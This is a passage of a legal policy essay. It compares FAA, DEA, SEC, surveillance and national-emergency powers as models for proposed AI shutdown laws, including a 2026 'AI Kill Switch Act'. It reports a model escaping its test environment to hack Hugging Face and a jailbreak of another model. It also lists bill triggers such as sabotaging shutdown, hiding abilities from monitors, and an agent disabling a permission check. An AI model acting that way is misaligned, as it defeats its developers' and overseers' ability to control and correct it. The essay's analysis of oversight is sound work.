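Pilots' groups and airlines objected to this assumption when the Board reviewed its rules between 2010 and 2012. The Board kept it in its final rule of October 2012, mostly for practical reasons. It had four law judges for the whole country, and they could not schedule a hearing, hear witnesses and write a decision in five days. Telephone hearings would have been quicker, but the Board thought judges could not assess witnesses' credibility well by telephone. It also noted that the full hearing comes soon afterwards.

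This is a fair objection to holding two trials in two months, but a weaker one to what several critics proposed. The National Air Transportation Association, which represents smaller operators, suggested as a minimum that judges presume the FAA's facts are true but let the other side rebut them. The Transport Workers Union wanted the FAA to show that it would probably win, which is roughly the test for a restraining order. A judge could apply either standard by reading sworn statements from both sides, and Judge Lin needed only 17 days for the far larger dispute in Anthropic's case.

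The 2012 rule did make one useful concession by requiring judges to consider, where appropriate, evidence about the emergency itself. The earlier proposal, NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), gave an example. The FAA had accused a pilot of refusing a random drug test by leaving before it was finished. The pilot showed that he had passed a breath test and, about three hours after giving an insufficient sample, a drug test at the same place, at his own expense. The judge granted his petition. The pilot only had to show that he was no immediate danger, not disprove the refusal. The FAA objected to the Board's use of this example, which suggests that such a ruling was still unusual.

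Congress also helped in August 2012 by passing the Pilot's Bill of Rights, which requires the FAA to hand over the releasable parts of its investigation report and ended the Board's duty to defer to the FAA's interpretation of its own regulations. Complaints continued. In December 2024 Hassing, in *Acting unethically?*, accused the FAA of using emergency cases to avoid a time limit. The Board can normally dismiss allegations more than six months old, but this generally does not apply when the FAA alleges that someone is unqualified, and such cases usually proceed as emergencies. Hassing is a lawyer for the pilots' association, so he sees the cases pilots want to fight. Still, he seems right that if declaring an emergency also rescues a late case, officials have a reason unrelated to danger to declare one.

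### The slower check

The full hearing has protected some people whom the five-day review might not have. On 24 May 2008 the FAA grounded Air Trek, an air ambulance company in Florida, and on 10 June it replaced the suspension with an emergency revocation. A law judge reversed the revocation in October, as AINonline's *NTSB Judge Reinstates Air Trek's Certificate* (2008) reported. The Board rejected the FAA's appeal on 22 April 2009, almost eleven months after the grounding, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009). A company can waive the 60-day timetable to prepare its defence, and Air Trek may have done so. The Board later made the FAA pay Air Trek's legal fees, which a winning party can recover when the agency's case lacked substantial justification, but those fees did not make up for eleven months of lost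 business.

A deadline also protects people less if nothing happens when the reviewer misses it. Shackelford's *Dismissal not required when ALJ fails to schedule hearing within 30 days* describes a pilot who argued that his revocation should end because the judge had not scheduled the hearing in time. The NTSB disagreed, calling the 30-day limit a deadline it had set for itself. In January 2026 the NTSB warned that if government funding lapsed at the end of the month, it would have to send all its law judges home and could hold no hearings, even emergency ones. A pilot grounded that week would have stayed grounded because Congress had not passed a budget. By contrast, an emergency wiretap under FISA ends by default if no judge approves it in time.

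### A stricter trigger at the DEA

The DEA registers everyone who legally handles controlled drugs, from manufacturers and wholesale distributors to pharmacies and doctors. A distributor without a registration cannot ship controlled drugs such as oxycodone. Section 824(d) of Title 21 lets the agency suspend a registration immediately if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The suspension lasts until the ordinary revocation proceedings and any court review end, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

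For decades, federal drug law did not define the "imminent danger" that justified an emergency suspension. In February 2012 the DEA suspended the registration of a Florida warehouse belonging to Cardinal Health, one of the country's largest drug distributors, over its oxycodone sales to four pharmacies. Cardinal sued, arguing that there was no imminent danger. Judge Reggie Walton blocked the suspension for a few weeks and then allowed it. Distributors complained that the DEA punished them for past sales without telling them clearly what it expected, and that sudden suspensions could leave patients without medicine.

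In April 2016 President Obama signed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which had passed both houses without a recorded vote. The act defines imminent danger as a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse unless the DEA suspends the registration at once. The threat must also result from the company's failure to meet its legal duties, including the duty to prevent diversion of drugs to illegal users.

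The law became notorious in October 2017, when the Washington Post and *60 Minutes* published a joint investigation. The Post reported that immediate suspension orders had fallen from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to six so far in 2017, during an epidemic of opioid deaths. It blamed a long lobbying campaign by the drug industry and called the 2016 law the campaign's greatest success. Tom Marino, the congressman who sponsored the bill, was then President Trump's nominee to lead national drug policy. He withdrew two days after the investigation appeared.

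The most authoritative criticism came from John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, who argued with Katherine Legel in the *Marquette Law Review* that the new definition made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a distributor immediately. A distributor is several steps away from the person who takes the drug, because it ships to a pharmacy, which then fills a doctor's prescription. To meet the definition, the DEA must connect the distributor's poor controls to a threat that is both likely and immediate, but a record of bad shipments is mainly evidence about the past.

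"Logically impossible" seems too strong. The definition includes drug abuse as well as death, and a warehouse that is still sending huge quantities of oxycodone to a corrupt pharmacy will very probably contribute to abuse within days. But the DEA would struggle to show an immediate threat from a distributor that stops suspicious shipments as soon as investigators arrive, even if its controls haven't improved.

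Defenders of the law replied that suspensions had fallen sharply before it existed. The Post's earlier reporting supports them, having found in October 2016 that the number fell from 65 in 2011 to nine in 2014, two years before Obama signed the law. Investigators told the paper that the DEA's lawyers had begun demanding much stronger evidence and were delaying cases. Florida had also cracked down on its notorious pain clinics around 2011, which may have left fewer obvious targets. So the 2016 law cannot have caused most of the fall, though it may have prevented a recovery and made the lawyers' caution permanent.

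A later case suggests that the power survived in a weakened form. In May 2018 the DEA immediately suspended the registration of Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor. A federal judge blocked the order within days, and the DEA withdrew it. The ordinary proceedings continued, and the agency ordered the registration revoked in May 2023, the Associated Press reported. One case cannot show how courts will generally read the definition. The five-year wait does show that the emergency power matters more when the ordinary procedure is slow.

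### Two places to put the restraint

| Part | FAA emergency order since 2000 | DEA immediate suspension since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency affecting air safety, which judges have read to include serious but old violations | A substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious harm or drug abuse |
| First outside review | A law judge at a separate agency, within five days | A federal court, if the company sues |
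| Review of the whole case | The Board, within 60 days | The DEA itself, with no fixed deadline for a decision, then a court |
| Default outcome | The order continues | The order continues |

The FAA's arrangement is the better model, though there is little evidence that it restrained the agency. It doesn't delay the government, and the FAA can clearly still use the power. The arrangement needs a reviewer who can question the government's facts and a definition of emergency that includes urgency. The DEA's history shows the risk of a stricter trigger. Such a trigger binds officials before they act, when they know least, in strong cases as well as weak ones. If it requires more certainty than anyone can have in time, officials may stop using the power.

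Under the FAA's timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling on the emergency within a week of Lutnick's order. The Kill Switch Act, one of the AI shutdown powers proposed in 2026, has similar deadlines. But a judge applying the Board's rules would have had to assume that the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials alleged, which was the main point in dispute. Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak would have helped it more. That claim bears on whether there was an emergency, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, keeping one model offline during an appeal protects hardly anyone.

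The DEA's requirement of an immediate threat would work poorly for AI. A developer, like a drug distributor, is several steps away from the harm, and a person who gets help with a pathogen from a model might need months to use it. Officials could have excellent evidence that the model gives such help and still be unable to show an immediate threat. Judge Corcoran's test from the phenformin case, which compares the danger with the length of the ordinary procedure, would work better, provided an independent reviewer checked the officials' comparison within a week.

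## Laws and orders that expire

FAA and DEA emergency orders both stay in force until someone ends them. Lawmakers can instead set an expiry date for each order, for the power to issue orders, or for both, so that they lapse unless someone renews them. Officials and legislators have often renewed both orders and powers without looking at the evidence again.

### Thirty-seven orders in a row

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can suspend trading in a stock for ten days without notice or a hearing. On 29 April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because Canadian police were investigating whether someone had manipulated the company's share price. It issued a new order each time the last one expired, 37 in all, and kept the suspension going until 2 May 1976. An earlier series of orders, over allegedly misleading press releases, had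 run from November 1973 to January 1975.

Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders without a lawyer. In October 1975 an appeals court told him to come back after a hearing that the SEC had offered during oral argument. He immediately asked for the hearing, did not get it, and sued again in April 1976. Nine days later the last order expired, so the SEC could question whether a court still had anything to decide.

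In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the case was not moot. A court can rule on an order that has already ended if it was too short for anyone to litigate in time and the same person can reasonably expect another. The ten-day orders were clearly too short, and another could reasonably be expected because the company, Canadian Javelin, had what Justice Rehnquist called "a history of sailing close to the wind". Without this rule, an agency could avoid losing by letting each order lapse before judgment. The same argument might have kept Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 from becoming moot, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls he had withdrawn.

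All nine justices agreed that the 37 orders were unlawful. The SEC had applied the ten-day limit to each order separately, so it could suspend trading in a stock indefinitely by reconsidering every ten days. The majority read the limit as the longest suspension that any "single set of circumstances" could justify. The same law required notice and a hearing before any longer measure, such as suspending a stock's registration for up to 12 months. Rehnquist concluded that the ten days were meant to give the SEC time to prepare one of those measures.

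The SEC objected that the slower steps took time and evidence. Rehnquist replied that many agencies say this about any procedure that lets the other side respond, and that Congress had decided ten days was enough. The SEC had in fact asked a court for an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of suspensions. It also argued that it had renewed suspensions since 1944 and that a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963. The majority held that an agency does not gain new powers by repeatedly exceeding its existing ones. Justice Blackmun was less sure, and would have allowed a few renewals in a real emergency, but not a year of them without explanation.

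By then the SEC had long been using the power on weaker cases. The opinion cites a 1961 legal treatise that described how the SEC had gradually begun using ten-day suspensions to keep stocks frozen while it worked through ordinary delisting cases. In a separate opinion, Justice Brennan mentioned one suspension that lasted 13 years and complained that nearly all the notices for Canadian Javelin contained the same boilerplate sentence. When the SEC finally agreed to hear Sloan, it required him to explain under oath why its conclusions were wrong, although it had not told him what they were.

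The Court left open whether the SEC could issue a second order after discovering a second, unrelated scheme. Brennan worried that the ruling would have no force unless the SEC gave reasons each time, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the facts were new. This is a weakness in applying *Sloan* to AI, because people find new jailbreaks for popular models all the time, and an official who wanted a second order would almost always have a new fact to cite. A stricter rule would require officials to show in writing that the new danger was serious enough to justify an emergency order by itself.

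The SEC appears to have stopped renewing trading suspensions one after another after 1978. Congress has since changed the limit to ten business days, and the SEC now usually states a short reason, such as doubts about a company's public statements. To keep a stock off the market for longer, it generally starts a case to revoke the registration, which includes a hearing. Trading in small stocks outside the main exchanges may still not recover when a suspension ends, because brokers generally cannot publish prices for them again until someone has reviewed current information about the company.

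Congress was more careful with the SEC's separate power to issue emergency rules for whole markets. These rules can last ten business days, and the SEC can extend them only up to a total of 30 calendar days. In September 2008 the SEC banned short selling, or betting on a fall in price, in about 800 financial stocks. It extended the ban once and let it end on 8 October, within the limit. A cap on the total is easier to enforce than the rule in *Sloan* because a court only has to count days.

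### What the surveillance deadlines produced

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an end date of 31 December 2005. It later set an end date for Section 702 of FISA, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target.

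| Deadline | Powers | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005, moved to March 2006 | 16 PATRIOT Act provisions | Made 14 permanent, set a new date for two, and added court challenges and audits | Permanence with some reform |
| December 2009 to May 2011 | Those two, plus one from 2004 | Extended them four times, unchanged | Extension |
| June 2015 | The same three | Let them lapse briefly, then renewed them and banned bulk collection | Reform |
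| December 2019, moved to March 2020 | The same three | Passed different bills in the two chambers and never reconciled them | Lapse |
| December 2012 | Section 702 | Extended it for five years, unchanged | Extension |
| December 2017, moved to January 2018 | Section 702 | Extended it for six years, with a narrow warrant rule for the FBI | Extension with slight reform |
| December 2023, moved to April 2024 | Section 702 | Extended it for two years, with new rules on FBI searches | Reform |
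| April 2026, moved to June 2026 | Section 702 | Failed to agree on an extension | Lapse, though collection continues |

Congress repeatedly had to decide whether to renew three surveillance powers: wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, orders for business records, and surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects not linked to any known group. It reconsidered most of the Patriot Act's original 16 expiring provisions only once, in 2006, when it made them permanent.

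Still, as part of the bargain over that first deadline, Congress ordered the Justice Department's Inspector General to audit the FBI's national security letters. The first audit report, in March 2007, exposed the exigent letters. The power to send national security letters was not due to expire in 2005, but members who wanted more oversight used the deadline on other powers to get the audit.

The same power over business records came up for renewal in 2011 and 2015, with very different results. In 2011 the government was already using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public could not object because the collection was secret, and Congress extended the power for four years. Edward Snowden leaked the programme in June 2013, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed the collection. Congress banned bulk collection the next month. The deadlines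 forced Congress to act in both years, but the information that led to reform came from a leak and a lawsuit.

The 2020 lapse had little to do with how well the three powers worked. Many Republicans had lost trust in FISA after the Inspector General's report on the surveillance of Carter Page, which had used different powers. The House and Senate passed competing bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the vote. The FBI could still use the lapsed powers in investigations that had already begun.

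### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 has the better record of producing reform. Congress has usually changed the law when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The main dispute is about what happens after collection, because the database includes messages Americans send to foreign targets, and the FBI can search it for those Americans without a warrant. In the 2024 renewal, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into law.

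The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal deadline probably explains only part of the drop, since the FBI had begun tightening its own rules before the 2024 law. But an agency that needs Congress to renew its power has a good reason to improve its practices beforehand.

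The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions in the hope of a longer deal, as the EFF recounts. On 11 June the House rejected another extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the lapse.

The warrant dispute was only one of the reasons for the lapse. Trump had announced that Bill Pulte would become acting Director of National Intelligence on 19 June, and had told him to start shrinking the office. Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte was in line for the job. Trump tied his own support to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). The deadline gave both sides leverage for demands unrelated to whether the surveillance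 was useful or abused.

The surveillance continued after the lapse. A court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time, and it reportedly did so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, any order or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. Collection can therefore continue until March 2027, and companies that refuse to cooperate can still face contempt of court. In 2008, the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier temporary law that had expired.

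This transition rule keeps investigations from ending abruptly, but it removes most of the pressure a deadline is supposed to create. Drafters of an AI shutdown law with a sunset clause would face the same choice. If orders survived the law that authorised them, an official could issue an open-ended order in the law's last week and keep a model offline indefinitely. A fixed expiry date on each order would prevent that.

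Some politicians also looked for ways to avoid a decision by Congress. On 6 June, before the lapse, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. In November supporters in both parties planned to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) noted that the Democratic majority taking office in January would probably reform the programme. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), privacy advocates complained that two senior Democrats were pushing for renewal before then. The renewal was still undecided on 18 November.

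The government's main argument is that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, a figure that Michigan Public (2026) repeats. This is a good reason not to abolish the programme. But the figure measures how much officials use the collected material, not what they would lose if the FBI needed a warrant to search it for information about Americans.

### Emergencies that last for decades

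The National Emergencies Act of 1976 combines yearly expiry with regular votes in Congress, and neither has worked well. Little recounts that Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The act ended all four. A new emergency now ends after a year unless the president publishes a continuation notice and sends it to Congress. Each chamber must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

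A president can renew an emergency with almost no explanation. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), signed on 3 November, extended it for another year. The notice's one-sentence reason is that relations "have not yet normalized" and work on agreements from January 1981 is still going on.

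The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. Most are the legal basis for economic sanctions, and many of those sanctions are probably justified. Ending the Iran emergency abruptly, for example, could cause real problems. But under the act, the president never has to show this to anyone else, because the president both seeks and approves each renewal.

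Expiry has occasionally ended an emergency. Nobody renewed the 2009 swine flu declaration, for example, and it seems to have run out. In 2018 the White House renewed a second Iran emergency, from 1995, about two months late. The Brennan Center considers it to have "technically lapsed" in the meantime, though this seems to have made no practical difference.

Presidents also declared emergencies to keep export regulations in force each time the old export control statute lapsed, which happened several times from 1983 onwards. George W. Bush did so in August 2001, and the Brennan Center's list shows that his emergency was still in force and was renewed in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed the permanent export law that Lutnick used against Fable 5. The old statute's sunset clause had little effect because the president could use emergency powers in place of the ones that expired.

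Congress ignored the six-monthly votes under the National Emergencies Act for more than forty years, and the act sets no penalty for doing so. In 2005 Representative George Miller used the act's procedure to force a House vote on an emergency that had suspended wage rules after Hurricane Katrina, and President Bush revoked the emergency before the vote took place. In March 2025 the House avoided votes on ending Trump's tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that no remaining day of that year's session counted as a calendar day for that purpose, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive.

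A vote to end an emergency is also much harder to win than Congress intended. The 1976 act let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both chambers, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive this way. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of both chambers (Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026).

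The border emergency of 2019 shows the difference this makes. President Trump declared it to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Congress has ended only one emergency by resolution, the one over COVID-19, and President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023.

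Without an effective check, presidents have declared emergencies in weaker cases. Apart from emergencies declared to impose sanctions, presidents had declared only five under the act before 2019, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). From 1981 until Trump's second term, presidents declared about seven emergencies of all kinds per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists nine that Trump declared in the first seven months of 2025.

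One of the nine was a national energy emergency, which Trump declared on his first day back in office because of insufficient energy production. Diamond notes that the administration was trying to stop wind power projects at the same time, and that Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Courts have been willing to decide what an emergency law allows, as when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. But courts often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question. Diamond wants them to examine the facts more closely when an administration repeatedly declares doubtful emergencies. That would help, but ending an emergency through a lawsuit is slower than having it expire on schedule.

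### What researchers have concluded

Research on sunset clauses relies mainly on legal argument and case studies. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) used political economy and historical examples to argue that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because a legislature can act early and decide again when it knows more. Gersen also argued that such laws have a drawback, since interest groups have to fight over the same law repeatedly. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) found that sunset clauses had a mixed record in counterterrorism laws. In *Snoozing Democracy* (2016), Antonios Kouroutakis and Sofia Ranchordás argued that an end date on emergency laws can help a country return to its ordinary legal protections, provided that legislatures do not extend the laws out of habit.

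None of the three is a controlled test. Legislatures put sunset clauses on their most controversial powers, so comparing those powers with permanent ones would be misleading. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done about Section 702 without a deadline. But Gersen's reasoning fits AI well, because officials writing a shutdown law today would know little about the models it might cover in five years.

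Whether a legislature lets a power expire depends heavily on politics, as examples from Britain and Canada show. From 2005, the British government could impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial, but Parliament had to renew the power every year. It did so each time, after short debates on a text that members could not amend, until it replaced the system in 2011. In Canada, two counterterrorism powers that police had hardly used were due to expire in 2007. The House of Commons, where the government had no majority, voted 159 to 124 against keeping them. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013.

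### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed making each renewal harder than the last. Under the plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a president could declare an emergency after a major terrorist attack and act alone for a week or two. After that, the emergency would end unless both chambers voted to continue it, by a growing share:

- more than 50% for the first two months;
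- 60% for the next two;
- 70% for the two after that;
- 80% for every further two months.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but later extensions need 60%.

Since *Chadha*, opponents of an emergency in the United States have needed two-thirds of both chambers to end it, whereas under Ackerman's plan 21 of 100 senators could end it after six months. The border emergency of 2019 would have failed the plan's first vote. The plan would have had less effect in the autumn of 2001, when the PATRIOT Act passed the House by 357 to 66, or 84%, and the Senate by 98 to 1. In December 2005 the House voted to renew its provisions by only 251 to 174, or 59%, which would not have met even the 60% requirement. The comparison is rough, because Ackerman was writing about temporary detention powers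 and not ordinary surveillance law, but it suggests that rising majority requirements would restrain a legislature mainly after the initial fear had faded.

Other scholars criticised the plan when it appeared. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that a country could keep its emergency rules separate from its ordinary law. David Cole objected to detaining people without individual suspicion, and thought that courts protect unpopular minorities better than votes do. In practice, a later Congress could also repeal the voting rule by a simple majority unless the rule were in the Constitution.

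The plan also gives a small minority great bargaining power. In 2026 the parties used the Section 702 deadline to fight over an appointment and an election bill, and under the plan 21 senators could make similar demands every two months. AI adds another difficulty, because a model's dangerous abilities do not fade as the shock of an attack does. A model that could help people make a pathogen would be just as dangerous in the seventh month, when a fifth of the Senate could bring it back by blocking an extension. Ackerman would presumably answer that a lasting danger needs an ordinary law, which is reasonable if Congress can pass one within six months.

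### Renewals that need new evidence

Expiry dates on single orders have led to a fresh decision on the evidence when officials had to persuade someone else to extend them. Under FISA's seven-day emergency rule, surveillance stops unless a judge approves a full application. After *Sloan*, the SEC has to do something similar to keep a stock off the market. The GDPR's three-month limit has the same effect only if a regulator that wants more time has to ask its European counterparts instead of issuing a second order. When officials could renew their own orders, as the SEC did 37 times and presidents still do every year, expiry led to paperwork rather than a fresh decision.

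The expiry of a power can force legislators to vote on renewing it, but they may vote for unrelated reasons or know too little to judge. Most of the deadlines that led to reform came after someone had made the facts public. Congress could arrange for this by requiring an inspector general to publish an account of every AI shutdown order, including those that a reviewer overturned, some months before the law expires. It could not guarantee a separate vote on renewal, because a later Congress could attach the renewal to the defence bill.

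## Three proposals for an AI shutdown power

In 2026, politicians and officials proposed three new powers to shut down AI systems. The first is in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. The second is in NC12, an amendment that British MPs proposed to a cybersecurity bill. The third is recommended in a report that California published in November. None was law by early December. The American bill and the British amendment set no end date for a shutdown order, so a company's protection against a mistaken order would depend on who reviews it and how soon.

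### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), cites two recent events. One was the June order, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". In the other, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

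The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It covers companies that offer such a system to others as a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes its weights for download is therefore not covered, which makes sense because it could not switch off other people's copies.

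The revenue test is badly drafted. Read literally, it counts only money from the system in question, and a new model such as Fable 5 earned nothing the year before. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's large models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the point, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule every year. But that power lets the official who issues the orders decide which companies can receive them.

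Companies covered by the act would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, block particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps when writing the detailed rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or returning customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a company to take any of the required actions after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would also have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order.

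### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

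The bill's examples of a loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Except for unintended conduct, an incident doesn't have to cause harm to count. Suppose a coding agent switches off a permission check to finish a task faster, and a programmer switches it back on a minute later. The agent has arguably altered a safety restriction without authorisation, which would be enough for an order. Companies would also have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. An official who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find grounds in its own reports, and a company that feared this would have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

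The bill's main restraint is that any order the Secretary issues must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a worldwide shutdown over the permission check would be unlawful. This rule improves on the export rules behind the June order, and a court could enforce it. However, the rule does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would do to users. The bill mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the general rules, not when issuing an order.

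The bill's trigger is also narrower than some supporters suggest, because an incident must occur before the Secretary can issue an order. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the phrase "credible risk" appears only in the passage on technical rules. The trigger therefore covers some harmless misbehaviour but excludes some of the gravest dangers. If a laboratory discovered that a popular model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and nobody had yet tried, the Secretary could do nothing under the bill.

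### The June and July cases

Lieu's office says that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". That is doubtful for the June order. Nobody reported that the jailbreak of Fable 5 caused deaths or large losses, or that the model tried to hide something or resist a shutdown. The model had followed instructions that its safeguards should have made it refuse. That could perhaps count as pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend, although the clause seems written for models that act on their own.

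Even then, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws, which is probably what Amazon's researchers did. Lutnick's stated worry, that foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models, is not on the list.

Anthropic would therefore have had a good argument under the bill that no covered incident had occurred, and a judge could have decided the question mostly by reading the definitions. But the bill would not stop the government from using export law again. An official who could not meet the new trigger could still send an is-informed letter and avoid most court review.

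The OpenAI incident is a better fit, because a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's systems is pursuing a goal its developer presumably did not intend. The exclusion for testing is again a difficulty, since OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during a structured test. The government could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test, and that red-teaming under the bill must take place in a controlled environment. The government's argument seems stronger, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The sponsors could easily add a sentence about systems that escape.

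If the trigger was met, the proportionality rule would still limit the order. GPT-5.6 was widely available to the public by 8 July. A proportionate order might have required OpenAI to stop the test and secure its test environment without affecting the service customers were using, unless the public version seemed likely to do the same thing.

The sponsors had good reason to exclude some test results, because developers would run fewer or easier tests if a bad result could get a product shut down. But the bill excludes all structured testing, whoever does it. If government scientists found in their own laboratory that a released model hid its abilities from monitors, their finding could not justify an order. The sponsors could have excluded only tests that a developer runs or commissions, which would protect honest developers and still let officials act on independent evidence.

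### An appeal to the same Secretary

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued it, to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails. The 48-hour and five-day periods match the FAA's emergency procedure, but a grounded pilot's request goes to a judge at a separate agency.

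The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court. The table shows the timeline for a company that petitions the Secretary at the last moment, gets no answer and goes to court the same day. The court dates are estimates based on the D.C. Circuit's pace in Anthropic's supply-chain case, in which it refused a stay 30 days after Anthropic filed and ruled after 200 days.

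| Time since the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The Secretary orders a shutdown; the company must comply, preserve the weights and usage data, and notify users where practicable |
| Hour 48 | The company petitions the Secretary on the last permitted day; the model stays off |
| Hour 168 (day 7) | The Secretary has not answered, which counts as a refusal; the company petitions the D.C. Circuit |
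| Day 37 | The court rules on a stay |
| Day 60 | The time limit for going to court expires |
| Day 207 | The court decides whether the order was lawful |

A court might well move faster for a model that millions of people had lost access to, but the bill doesn't require it to. If the court refused a stay, the model would be offline for almost seven months before any independent person ruled on the evidence.

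The bill does not require the company to ask the Secretary for reconsideration first, so it could petition the court in the first hour. That might be the better choice, because American courts generally treat an order as not yet final for a party that has asked the agency to reconsider it. A company that asked the Secretary first could lose a week before a court would hear its case.

The rule on silence also weakens the court's review. Judges usually assess an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. The Secretary could reject a petition without giving reasons, and the bill does not require the original order to include reasons or evidence either. The bill requires a report to Congress stating the finding behind the order, but sets no deadline for it. An easy change would be to count silence as granting the petition, so that the Secretary would have to answer in writing within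 five days to keep the model offline.

The 48-hour limit suits a company that denies there was an incident, but not one that accepts there was a flaw and needs time to fix it. Under the bill, Anthropic would have had no right to a second petition once its new classifier worked. The bill doesn't specify when or how an order ends, so a company with a good fix would have to negotiate, much as Anthropic did.

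The bill is clearly better than the law Lutnick used in one respect, because it doesn't exempt shutdown orders from the Administrative Procedure Act. The D.C. Circuit could therefore consider whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable on the evidence. But the same court deferred heavily to the government over Anthropic's supply-chain designation, and it would review the department's file without hearing witnesses.

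The bill gives only the company the right to petition the court. It does not expressly extend that right to customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order. Nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might never learn what happened.

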